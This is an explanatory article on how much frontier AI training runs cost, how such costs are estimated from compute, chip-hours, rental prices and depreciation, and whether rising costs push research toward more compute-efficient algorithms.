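# The cost of training frontier AI models, and whether it drives algorithmic efficiency

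## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A frontier AI model is one that ranks among the most compute-intensive or most capable at its release. To train one, a company typically runs thousands of specialized chips for several months. Around 2023 and 2024, the usual cost was $100 million to $200 million. Many observers expected costs of that size to push research toward algorithms that need less computing. That expectation combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false, and telling them apart requires a few technical terms.

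### Training runs and FLOP

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run sets those numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the development of a model into design, training and enhancement, and identifies training as the most compute-intensive part.

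The run begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token (a short piece of text) across an enormous body of text, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. In post-training, developers then show the model examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and reward the successes. This turns a text predictor into a system that follows instructions and works through problems.

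Pretraining used to take nearly all the computing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that fine-tuning on example answers added only about 1% to the pretraining compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, it puts the share of post-training at roughly 20%. A cost quoted for "training" may therefore leave out post-training, which has become expensive.

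The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of such operations in a run. (FLOP per second is a different thing, the speed of a chip.) For most language models a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben and colleagues explain the six as the sum of the operations per parameter in two passes for each token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token, takes about two. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or four.

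For a small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for frontier training, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of a chip's peak. At 40% of peak, training this model on a single H100 would take 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days.

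The rule omits some computation, mainly the comparisons between tokens, which grow with the length of the text. The omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. The correction is larger for "mixture of experts" models, which activate only part of the network for each token, so only the active parameters count. This design is itself an algorithm that saves compute.

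### Why each further gain costs a multiple of the last

A scaling law is an empirical regularity that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts text, and the usual form is a power law:

loss = a × compute^(−α)

Here a and α are constants that researchers fit to past runs. With α at 0.05, close to the value that researchers at OpenAI found for language models in 2020, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. A second 11% reduction takes a hundred times the original compute. Each further reduction of the same percentage multiplies the compute required by ten again, and the cost too if the price of computing stays constant.

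Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates the same point with round numbers. A $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Going from 20% to 40% would then cost an extra $9 million, and going from 40% to 60% an extra $90 million.

The gains from more compute are expensive but predictable, and both facts matter here. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) suggested that developers could use scaling curves to project how much compute a given accuracy would require, and plan their hardware around it. Nobody has a comparable curve to predict what an untried research idea will yield.

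The regularity is most reliable for loss. Erben and colleagues find that compute does not reliably predict performance on any individual task. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, warns that improving models by making them bigger is less straightforward than people now assume, even though the whole industry depends on it.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

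Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a laboratory needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score, and a new method reaches it with half as much, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is a factor of two.

The laboratory can now train the same model for half the price, or it can use the full 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the old method, as if it had doubled its cluster.

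Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a fixed baseline, so it measures both sources of progress on one scale. A laboratory that triples its physical compute and adopts a method that doubles its algorithmic efficiency increases its effective compute sixfold. This calculation assumes that the method saves the same proportion of compute at every size of run, which is not always true.

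Two other kinds of saving are easy to confuse with this one. Cheaper or faster hardware lowers the price of each operation but not the number of operations. Compression makes a finished model cheaper to use but may not reduce the cost of training. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, note that several popular techniques for producing smaller networks barely reduce training costs and in many cases raise them.

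### Three versions of the claim

"High training costs drive algorithmic efficiency" can mean any of these:

- (a) The effort claim: high cost raises the amount of work and money that goes into efficiency.
- (b) The diversion claim: high cost moves money and people away from scale.
- (c) The speed claim: high cost makes efficiency improve faster than it otherwise would.

The effort claim can hold while the diversion claim fails. In its first year, a hypothetical laboratory spends $100 million on its final training run and $10 million on research into cheaper methods. In the second year, a competitive run costs $400 million. A method that saves a tenth of the compute is now worth $40 million instead of $10 million, so the laboratory raises its efficiency budget to $40 million. The higher cost of training has increased the effort put into efficiency, but it has not diverted money from scale.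 The laboratory spends four times as much on scale as it did the year before, and it still spends ten dollars on the run for every dollar of efficiency research.

Amodei describes the actual industry in similar terms. He says better methods cause companies "to spend more, not less, on training models", because a smarter model is so valuable that they put every saving into the next run. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic and was arguing in January 2025 for American export controls on chips, a policy that makes little sense unless chips stay decisive. That is a reason to treat his description with some caution, although he also has direct knowledge because he sets such a budget.

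The speed claim is harder to establish than the other two. More effort may achieve little if researchers have already found the easy savings. High computing costs could also slow efficiency gains, because researchers have to test each idea in trial runs, and a given budget covers fewer runs when computing is expensive. And if costs and efficiency rise in the same years, that alone doesn't show that higher costs caused the efficiency gains.

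A related argument concerns companies that cannot get enough chips, whatever they are willing to pay. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* says "Scarcity fosters innovation" and credits the American controls with pushing Chinese companies toward methods that use less computing power. A chip shortage and a high training cost are different pressures, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

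Forecasts of whether AI progress will slow when training budgets stop growing depend on whether cost drives algorithmic efficiency. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that growth in the computing power of the largest training systems would then fall from about 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold. If tight budgets speed up efficiency gains, better algorithms could make up for part of that loss. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that the search for better algorithms may need ever more computing power, in which case algorithmic progress would slow too.

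### Where the claim comes from

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) is an influential early statement of the claim. Synced (2020), a technology news site, quotes lead author Neil Thompson of MIT as saying that the study began after talks by big companies, which described models that were outgrowing even their enormous computing resources.

The paper first argues from theory that prediction error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so a k-fold improvement in performance needs at least k² times the data. Deep networks work well when they have more parameters than data points, so the number of parameters has to grow by k² too. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it grows at least as k⁴. A tenfold improvement would therefore take at least ten thousand times the compute.

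In practice, the scaling was worse. The group collected 1,058 papers across five applications of deep learning. In image classification, on the standard ImageNet test, compute had grown with roughly the ninth power of performance (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9). At the ninth power, halving the error rate takes 2⁹, or 512, times the compute. The best systems of the day had an error rate of 11.5%. Under the more optimistic of the group's two fitted curves, reaching 5% would cost about $100 billion, and reaching 1% would cost $100 quintillion.

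The group used these sums to argue that the field would either find much more efficient methods or stagnate; it did not expect anyone to pay them. In 2021 Thompson and colleagues repeated the point for a general audience, writing that researchers faced with "skyrocketing costs" would find cheaper ways to solve these problems or give them up.

This argument concerns what would have to happen once money ran out. It does not measure how much effort laboratories put into efficiency or whether that effort responds to cost, and it leaves out the possibility that someone would keep paying. In 2021 the group could present the more than $4 million that OpenAI spent on GPT-3, its 2020 language model, as a sign of strain. Within about three years, the usual figure for a leading model was at least 25 times as high.

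Some of the group's own examples are also evidence against the speed claim, because they show high costs leading to fewer experiments. OpenAI found a mistake in its implementation of GPT-3 but left it in place because retraining would have cost too much. For the same reason, DeepMind deliberately did not try alternative designs for an important component of its system for playing the video game StarCraft II. The 2020 paper also acknowledges that algorithmic improvement may require more computing power. Thompson has since made a milder forecast than the original warning, in WIRED's *The AI Industry’s Scaling Obsession Is Headed for a Cliff*, that the advantage of giant models over smaller ones will very likely start to narrow in the next five to ten years.

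Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who went on to lead the research group Cohere For AI, came at the matter from another side. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) criticized a "bigger is better" race among the major laboratories and compared it to building a ladder to the moon. One of its examples is a pair of image classifiers, Inception V3 and V4. The number of parameters nearly doubled from one to the other, from 21.8 million to 41.1 million, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80%. (The essay also cites an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3, three times the figure that Thompson's group gave for the same model.)

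Hooker did not assume that cost would push the field to change its approach. Chips designed for deep neural networks make those networks cheaper to run and alternatives far more expensive to try, so heavy spending on hardware can tie a field more closely to the approach it already has.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, reports that Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. This is limited evidence of algorithmic efficiency, because parameters are only one factor in training compute. A model with a twentieth of the parameters and twenty times the training tokens takes just as much compute to train. Hooker also documents better data and training methods, which are more relevant because they can reduce the compute needed for a given result.

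The same essay gives a reason to doubt the diversion claim. Hooker writes that, inside a company, proposing a bigger model is less risky than proposing an alternative optimization technique, and a bigger model fits quarterly planning. Harvard Magazine reports that Hooker has proposed public ratings of the energy used to train each model, like those for buildings, to put outside pressure on companies. Hooker returned to the argument in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Dubach (2026) observes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that this later essay appeared just as the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to infrastructure for AI chips.

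## What one training run costs

The figure of $100 million to $200 million comes from an executive's remark and a set of estimates by outside researchers. The remark and the estimates measure different things, and neither comes from a laboratory's accounts.

### Where the usual figure comes from

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. At an MIT event a few weeks later, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether training it had cost $100 million. Altman said it had cost more than that but did not elaborate (TechSpot, *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*).

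Altman's remark gives only a minimum. He did not say whether the sum covered only the final training run or also the experiments before it, or whether it included salaries. OpenAI used Microsoft's data centers, so the sum is most naturally read as a rental bill, but that is a guess.

The estimates come from the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and are based on work by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $78.4 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191.4 million. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives nearly the same figures for those two models and adds $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $107 million for Grok-2, from Elon Musk's xAI.

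All of these costs are based on cloud prices. The researchers estimated how many hours of chip time the final run took, multiplied that by a market rental price, and adjusted for inflation. Google and Meta trained on their own chips, so neither paid this rent. The figures are also much less precise than they look. The estimate for the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design underlies nearly all current language models, fell from about $900 to about $670 between the two editions.

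GPT-4's training cost falls within the usual range only by Sam Altman's account. The AI Index estimates that it cost about a fifth less than the bottom of that range. The upper half of the range assumes rental prices for computing hardware that Google and Meta did not pay.

### Three ways to price a run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how to make such estimates. Its lead researchers also produced the AI Index figures. The paper defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten most compute-intensive models at its release, which is a stricter definition than most writers use. This gave the researchers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, which they combined with 142 historical prices for chips and chip rental.

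The simplest of their methods is the cloud price:

cloud-price cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. For each model, the group looked up what the developer's most likely cloud provider charged for that type of chip at about the right date. They used the price for a three-year commitment by default, because quotes they requested from providers showed that large customers can pay much less than the list price. Rental prices have the advantage of covering the provider's electricity and networking, but they also cover its profit, which a company that owns its chips does not have to pay.

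Their preferred method is amortized cost, which charges the run for the value that the hardware loses while the run is going on. It starts with the price of a chip together with its share of the server and network. The group then reduces this price for the chip's age:

value at start = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The 0.14 is a rate of depreciation in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. It comes from the speed at which newer chips offer more performance per dollar. Since 10^(−0.14) is about 0.72, a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year, 52% after two, and so on. The cost of the run is then:

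amortized hardware cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The middle term converts chip-hours into chip-years, since a year has 8,760 hours. The last part, 0.14 × ln 10, is about 0.32, the annual rate at which the chip is losing value when the run begins. The formula approximates a curve with a straight line, which slightly overstates the loss over a full year (32% instead of 28%), but the error is negligible over a few months.

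Electricity comes on top:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × average share of rated power in use × building overhead × chip-hours

The group assumes that Nvidia's chips draw 75% of their rated power on average. Cooling and power distribution add 10% at the largest cloud companies and 25% elsewhere.

The first two methods cover only the cost of the final training run. The third covers the model's whole development by adding staff costs and multiplying the final run's compute by a factor to account for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning.

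There is little evidence for that factor. The smaller versions of GPT-3 in OpenAI's paper add 14% to the compute of the main run, which is certainly too little to cover all the experiments. For BLOOM, an open model by an international research collaboration, smaller models took about 63% of the compute. Meta, which built OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3, estimated that the total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run. Cottier and colleagues used a 90% range of 1.2 to 4 for the factor, with a median of 2.2.

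To estimate staff costs, the researchers counted the contributors named in each model's paper (25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4, 941 for Gemini Ultra) and guessed how much of their working time each had spent on the model, typically about a fifth. They then multiplied the total time by a median compensation of $330,000 a year, including equity.

The estimates from this method cover only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. Excluding equity, the staff share drops to between 19% and 33%. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because it has a very long list of contributors and partly because Google gets its own hardware cheaply.

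Excluding salaries, chips account for 44% of the amortized cost of the final run on average, the rest of the server for 29%, and the network between servers for 17%. Energy accounts for only 9%, although finding enough electricity in one place can be difficult.

### Why the rent can mislead

Training costs estimated from cloud prices are about twice as high on average as those from the amortized method. But both methods show costs growing at a similar rate, about 2.5-fold a year using cloud prices and 2.4-fold using the amortized method.

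For a single model, the gap can be much wider than a factor of two. Gemini Ultra comes to $191 million at cloud prices but $30 million by the amortized method. Google trained it on TPUs, chips that it designs and rents out but does not sell, so the group had to estimate what a TPU costs Google. For one generation, they put the manufacturing cost at $2,203 and the price of an equally fast Nvidia chip at $12,119, and took the geometric mean, about $5,200. The real cost could be much higher or lower. But even at the top of the group's stated uncertainty for TPU-trained models, a factor of five, Gemini Ultra would have cost Google $150 million, which is still less than the cloud-price figure.

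The top of the usual range is roughly what an outsider would have had to pay Google to train Gemini Ultra. That figure is weak evidence of what Google itself gave up to train the model.

### GPT-4, step by step

OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and took about 95 days on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips (the generation before the H100). Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the duration as 90 to 100 days.

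These inputs are based on second-hand reports. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, uses GPT-4 as the example for its lowest confidence grade, "Speculative", which allows for an error of up to 31-fold in either direction. The grade reflects the least certain of a model's recorded values for compute, parameters and data, so the compute figure may be more accurate than this range.

The number of chip-hours is:

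25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours = 57 million chip-hours

An A100 peaks at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 57 million chip-hours at peak speed would yield 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 33% of this, within the 30% to 50% range that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. The inputs are therefore consistent, although this is a weak test because Epoch AI calculated the compute from the same reports about chips and duration. Once the chip-hours are fixed, this percentage does not affect the dollar cost.

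Dividing the AI Index's estimate of $78 million by 57 million chip-hours gives a rent of about $1.37 per chip-hour. At $1.40 the run would cost $80 million, and at $2 it would cost $114 million. At any rent above $1.75, the final run alone would cost more than $100 million, as Altman's remark requires.

**Buying.** Cottier and colleagues price an A100 at $15,000 in 2020. They multiply by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network:

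$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600 per chip

For 25,000 chips, that makes $766 million. The group's own figure for the cluster is about $800 million.

**Depreciation.** The A100 came out in May 2020, and the group allows 90 days for delivery. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so the run began around May 2022, some 1.75 years after the chips became available. By then each would have kept 10^(−0.14 × 1.75), or 57%, of its value, which is about $17,400. The 57 million chip-hours are about 6,500 chip-years, so the hardware cost is:

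$17,400 × 6,500 × 0.32 ≈ $37 million

Energy adds about $3 million, assuming 0.8 kilowatts of rated power per chip (including its share of the server) and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. This brings the total to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues report.

That result does not depend much on the unusual depreciation formula. Writing off the $766 million in equal parts over five years would charge $40 million in hardware costs to the same 95 days. The group also varied the depreciation rate and found that the effects partly cancel out, because chips that depreciate faster lose more value during the run but are worth less when it starts. Raising the rate from 0.14 to 0.18 increased costs by only 10% on average.

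The group estimates that the amortized hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments, was $90 million. They do not state a total cost in the text, but if hardware made up between 47% and 64% of it, as in their four cases, the total was between $140 million and $190 million.

The same model can therefore carry any of these price tags:

| Cost of GPT-4 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| about $40 million | hardware value used up in the final run, plus energy |
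| about $80 million | rent for the final run at $1.40 per chip-hour |
| about $90 million | hardware value used up over the whole development |
| about $114 million | rent for the final run at $2 per chip-hour |
| $140 million to $190 million | whole development, including staff and energy |
| about $800 million | purchase of the cluster |

All six are defensible answers to what GPT-4 cost, and at least three are consistent with Altman's figure of "more than $100 million."

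The differences matter for the claim that cost drives efficiency, because each figure implies a different reward for saving compute. A new method that cut GPT-4's training compute by a tenth would have saved $4 million at the amortized cost, less than many research projects cost, or $8 million at the $1.40 rent. If OpenAI's partner could have built a cluster with a tenth fewer chips, it would have saved about $80 million.

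If a company discovers a more efficient training method before it buys chips, it can reduce the number it has to buy. After the purchase, the method saves little cash beyond electricity, because the money is already spent and the chips lose value whether or not they are in use. The method still frees chip-hours, but their value depends on what else the company wants to run.

### How good the estimates are

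Cottier and colleagues ran simulations to see how errors in the inputs combine. For models trained on ordinary commercial chips, their 90% range for the amortized cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. For GPT-4, that range is $12 million to $160 million. The purchase price of a cluster can be estimated more precisely, to within a factor of two, because it doesn't require guessing how long the chips ran.

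They could compare their estimates with reported costs for only two models:

- **OPT-175B.** Meta's logbook records 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate was $1.5 million, which is 25% too low, and the amortized estimate was $0.7 million, 65% too low.
- **BLOOM.** The project cost about $3 million including experiments, and the final run took 37% of its energy, which suggests about $1.2 million for that run. The cloud-price estimate was $2 million and the amortized estimate $0.8 million.

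The amortized method underestimated the cost both times. The group still recommends it for frontier models, arguing that large developers pay less than public rental prices. That is plausible, but two models that each cost a few million dollars can't confirm it for runs thirty or a hundred times as expensive.

### From FLOP to dollars

For many models the chip-hours are unknown, and researchers have only an estimate of the training compute. They can still convert it into a cloud-price cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

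cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times as much computation as GPT-4's, takes 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

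Neither utilization nor price is usually public. The cost of the same 10²⁶ FLOP moves with them as follows:

| Utilization | $1.50 per hour | $2 per hour | $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $211 million | $281 million | $421 million |
| 30% | $140 million | $187 million | $281 million |
| 40% | $105 million | $140 million | $211 million |
| 50% | $84 million | $112 million | $169 million |

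The cost differs by a factor of five between opposite corners of the table, even though algorithmic efficiency is the same. A falling price for a given model is therefore poor evidence of better algorithms unless we also know how much compute it took.

The AI Index's estimate of $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B shows how much the assumed GPU rental price matters. At 40% utilization, the model's 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP take 28.5 million H100-hours, which cost $57 million at $2 an hour. A total of $170 million requires a price of about $6 an hour. Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports that Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is nine times the cost of Llama 3. If that refers to the 405B model, the implied cost is about $54 million, close to the lower result. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the AI Index matched the model to a cloud company's published price,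 whereas Epoch AI's more recent estimates use a general market rate of about $2 an hour.

At that rate, one of the three or four models that make up the usual range drops out of it. (The $6 million or so that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model is also a cloud-price cost, so it belongs beside the $57 million and not beside the price of a cluster.)

The formula gives a reasonable answer for one model whose cost an executive has described more specifically than Altman did. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which comes to about $50 million at 40% utilization and $2 an hour. Amodei has said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". The agreement is encouraging but loose, since Epoch AI inferred the compute from the model's benchmark scores.

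Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The chips spend much of this stage generating text, which uses them less fully than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. Under either assumption, an operation in post-training costs several times as much as one in pretraining.

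A model might use 80% of its training FLOP for pretraining, at 40% utilization, and 20% for reinforcement learning, at 10% utilization. Both parts would take the same number of chip-hours, so reinforcement learning would account for half the cost. Estimating the cost by assuming 40% utilization throughout would understate it by more than a third.

The number format also changes the result, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. For a model trained with 8-bit numbers, Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 50% higher. Each operation then costs correspondingly less, provided the model learns as well in that format.

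### What the estimates leave out

Cottier and colleagues include the cost of the computers and network inside the data center, but leave out the rest of the facility and the cost of acquiring training data. Their staff figures cover researchers, engineers and their managers, but not the people who operate the data center. Cloud prices include some of these omitted costs indirectly, since the provider has to recover what it spends on buildings and technicians.

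The amortized method also leaves out financing, which can be a large omission for a company that borrows to buy its chips. At 8% annual interest, an $800 million loan costs about $17 million over 95 days, which would add more than 40% to the estimate for GPT-4. The method also leaves out the value the cluster loses in the idle weeks between runs, because it counts only the hours each run used.

The factor of 1.2 to 4 for development covers failed attempts on the way to a particular release. But if a company trains a large model and then abandons it, that expense is not counted in the cost of any released model. Denain and Wu list such models among the uses of compute before a final run, along with experiments and synthetic data (training text that other models generate). They find that final runs account for only a minority of R&D compute spending.

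### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Two models from 2025 have public estimates far above the usual range. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cluster size comes partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with every input at its low end and $1.2 billion with every input at its high end, though all three are unlikely to be off in the same direction.

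Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour. It extrapolated the chip-hours from what xAI had disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates the compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is consistent with the chip-hours only if the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak. That is above the typical range, and especially high for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Either xAI used a faster number format for part of the run, or one of the two estimates is wrong. At 40% utilization and the same hourly price, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $700 million.

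Other models released the same year cost much less to train. Denain and Wu estimate $18 million for Hailuo 02, a video generator from the Chinese company MiniMax, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million.

For the leading models of 2026, outsiders lack most of the inputs that these formulas need. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Its research and development chapter no longer has the section on training costs that appeared in the two previous editions.

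In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to an amortized cost of roughly $400 million in 2023 dollars. Amodei said in July 2024 that runs costing around $1 billion were already under way, but no central estimate for a named model is close to that.

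## How fast the cost has grown

The most expensive known training run now costs about ten times what GPT-4's did in 2023. This rise is part of a much longer trend in which developers have bought far more computing each year, while the price of each operation has fallen.

### What the trend studies measured

Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023) covers 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Cottier estimated each system's cost by dividing its training compute by the number of operations a dollar of hardware would deliver, assuming that a chip lasts two years and runs at 35% of its peak speed. Costs grew about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56). In one version of the estimate, the typical system's cost rose from two cents in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022.

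For the 25 largest systems since late 2015, cost grew much more slowly, by 0.2 orders of magnitude, or about 1.6-fold, a year. This is largely because of how the systems were selected. Cottier picked systems whose compute was far above the average for their time, and two early ones, the Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used so much that later systems seemed small by comparison. Cottier also pointed out that the cost of the largest runs cannot grow more slowly than the average for long, because the average would overtake it.

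In 2024 Cottier and colleagues used their top-ten rule instead. Its threshold rises as the field grows and does not depend on how many smaller models the database includes. They found similar growth rates when they used the top three, five or twenty models, but slower growth when they selected models by their distance above the trend, because that rule left out many early models.

To get a growth rate from 41 scattered estimates, the group used log-linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the logarithm of cost against release date:

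log₁₀(cost) = a + b × years

The slope b was 0.38, so cost grew by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, each year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling every nine months or slightly longer. Release date accounts for 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. The rest is differences between models released around the same time.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, because only an error that changes over the years can distort it. If every estimate were half the true cost, the growth rate would be the same. This is why the higher estimates based on cloud prices grow at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year (2.1 to 3.1), across 36 models.

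The cost estimates for Google's chips may contain such an error. Excluding the models Google trained on its own TPUs raises estimated growth from 2.4-fold to about 3-fold a year. The group estimates that a TPU cost Google about $5,000 in every generation from 2015 to 2021, while the price of Nvidia's leading chip rose from $5,699 in 2016 to $15,000 in 2020. On these figures, Google was paying about a third of the price of Nvidia's A100 by 2021 for a chip nearly as fast. Gemini Ultra's estimated cost is $10 million lower than GPT-4's, although it used more than twice as much compute. A low estimate near the end of the trend line reduces the growth rate, and Google's early game-playing programs probably reduce it further by raising the start of the line.

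The higher rate is based on only 22 models, but it uses prices buyers actually paid. The true rate up to 2023 was probably between 2.4 and 3.

### More computing at a lower price

A training bill is a quantity of computing multiplied by its price, so the growth rates are related like this:

growth in cost = growth in training compute ÷ growth in operations per dollar

Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. For models in the top ten by compute, growth slowed around 2018, to 4.2-fold a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). It may have slowed because early experiments were small compared with the chips available, so researchers could scale them up quickly, whereas runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Including the two AlphaGo programs, which are outliers, lowers the 4.2-fold estimate to 3.3-fold. Language models reached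 the frontier around 2020, and their compute has grown about 5-fold a year since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, still gives that rate.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Fortune that compute grew about 4-fold a year and efficiency about 1.3-fold, so the cost roughly tripled each year (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). The efficiency figure matches the growth in operations per dollar that Epoch AI had measured for graphics chips.

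But the measured growth in cost, 2.4-fold a year, is lower than that. Most of the gap probably comes from number formats. Cottier and colleagues used a depreciation rate equivalent to 1.38-fold a year, which is the growth in operations per dollar for 32-bit numbers. Dividing 4.2 by 1.38 gives 3.0. Over the same years, however, developers moved to 16-bit and then 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. In an analysis of the power that training draws, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits these shorter formats with an eightfold gain over about ten years, or 1.23-fold a year. With that gain included, operations per dollar grew by 1.38 × 1.23 = 1.7-fold a year. Dividing 4.2 by 1.7 gives 2.5, close to the measured 2.4.

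The close match is partly luck. Developers have also kept their chips busier, raising utilization by about 1.1-fold a year in the few models with data. Accounting for that would lower the predicted growth to 2.2-fold a year, below the measured rate. The separate trends don't combine to match the overall growth exactly, because each comes from a different set of models.

Longer training runs also complicate the comparison. Extending a run raises its compute and amortized cost in the same proportion, so the amortized cost per operation does not change. The purchase price of the cluster also stays the same, so a developer can double a run's compute by doubling its length without buying more chips.

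Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into its physical parts:

| Part | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold |
| Utilization | about 1.1-fold |

These multiply to 4.0, slightly less than the 4.2 measured directly, because one or more of the parts is unknown for many models.

Training costs rose because developers used more chips for longer. Chip-hours, the number of chips times the length of the run, grew by 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6-fold a year, nearly the same rate as cost. The cost of a chip-hour therefore stayed about the same, even though each year a chip-hour delivered about 1.4 times as many operations as the year before.

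Over four years at these rates, a laboratory's training compute would grow about 310-fold and its training cost 33-fold, so each operation would cost about a ninth as much. GPT-4 and Grok 4, released 28 months apart, fit this pattern. Training compute rose about 24-fold between them, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the training cost rose tenfold, the cost per operation fell by a factor of about 2.4.

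*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) confirms that the price of computing has fallen. It finds that speed at 16-bit precision doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s to 2025, while release prices doubled only about every five years. Operations per dollar therefore grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Memory size and bandwidth grew more slowly, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Chips that have to wait for data cannot use all of their extra speed, so the gain in practice may have been smaller.

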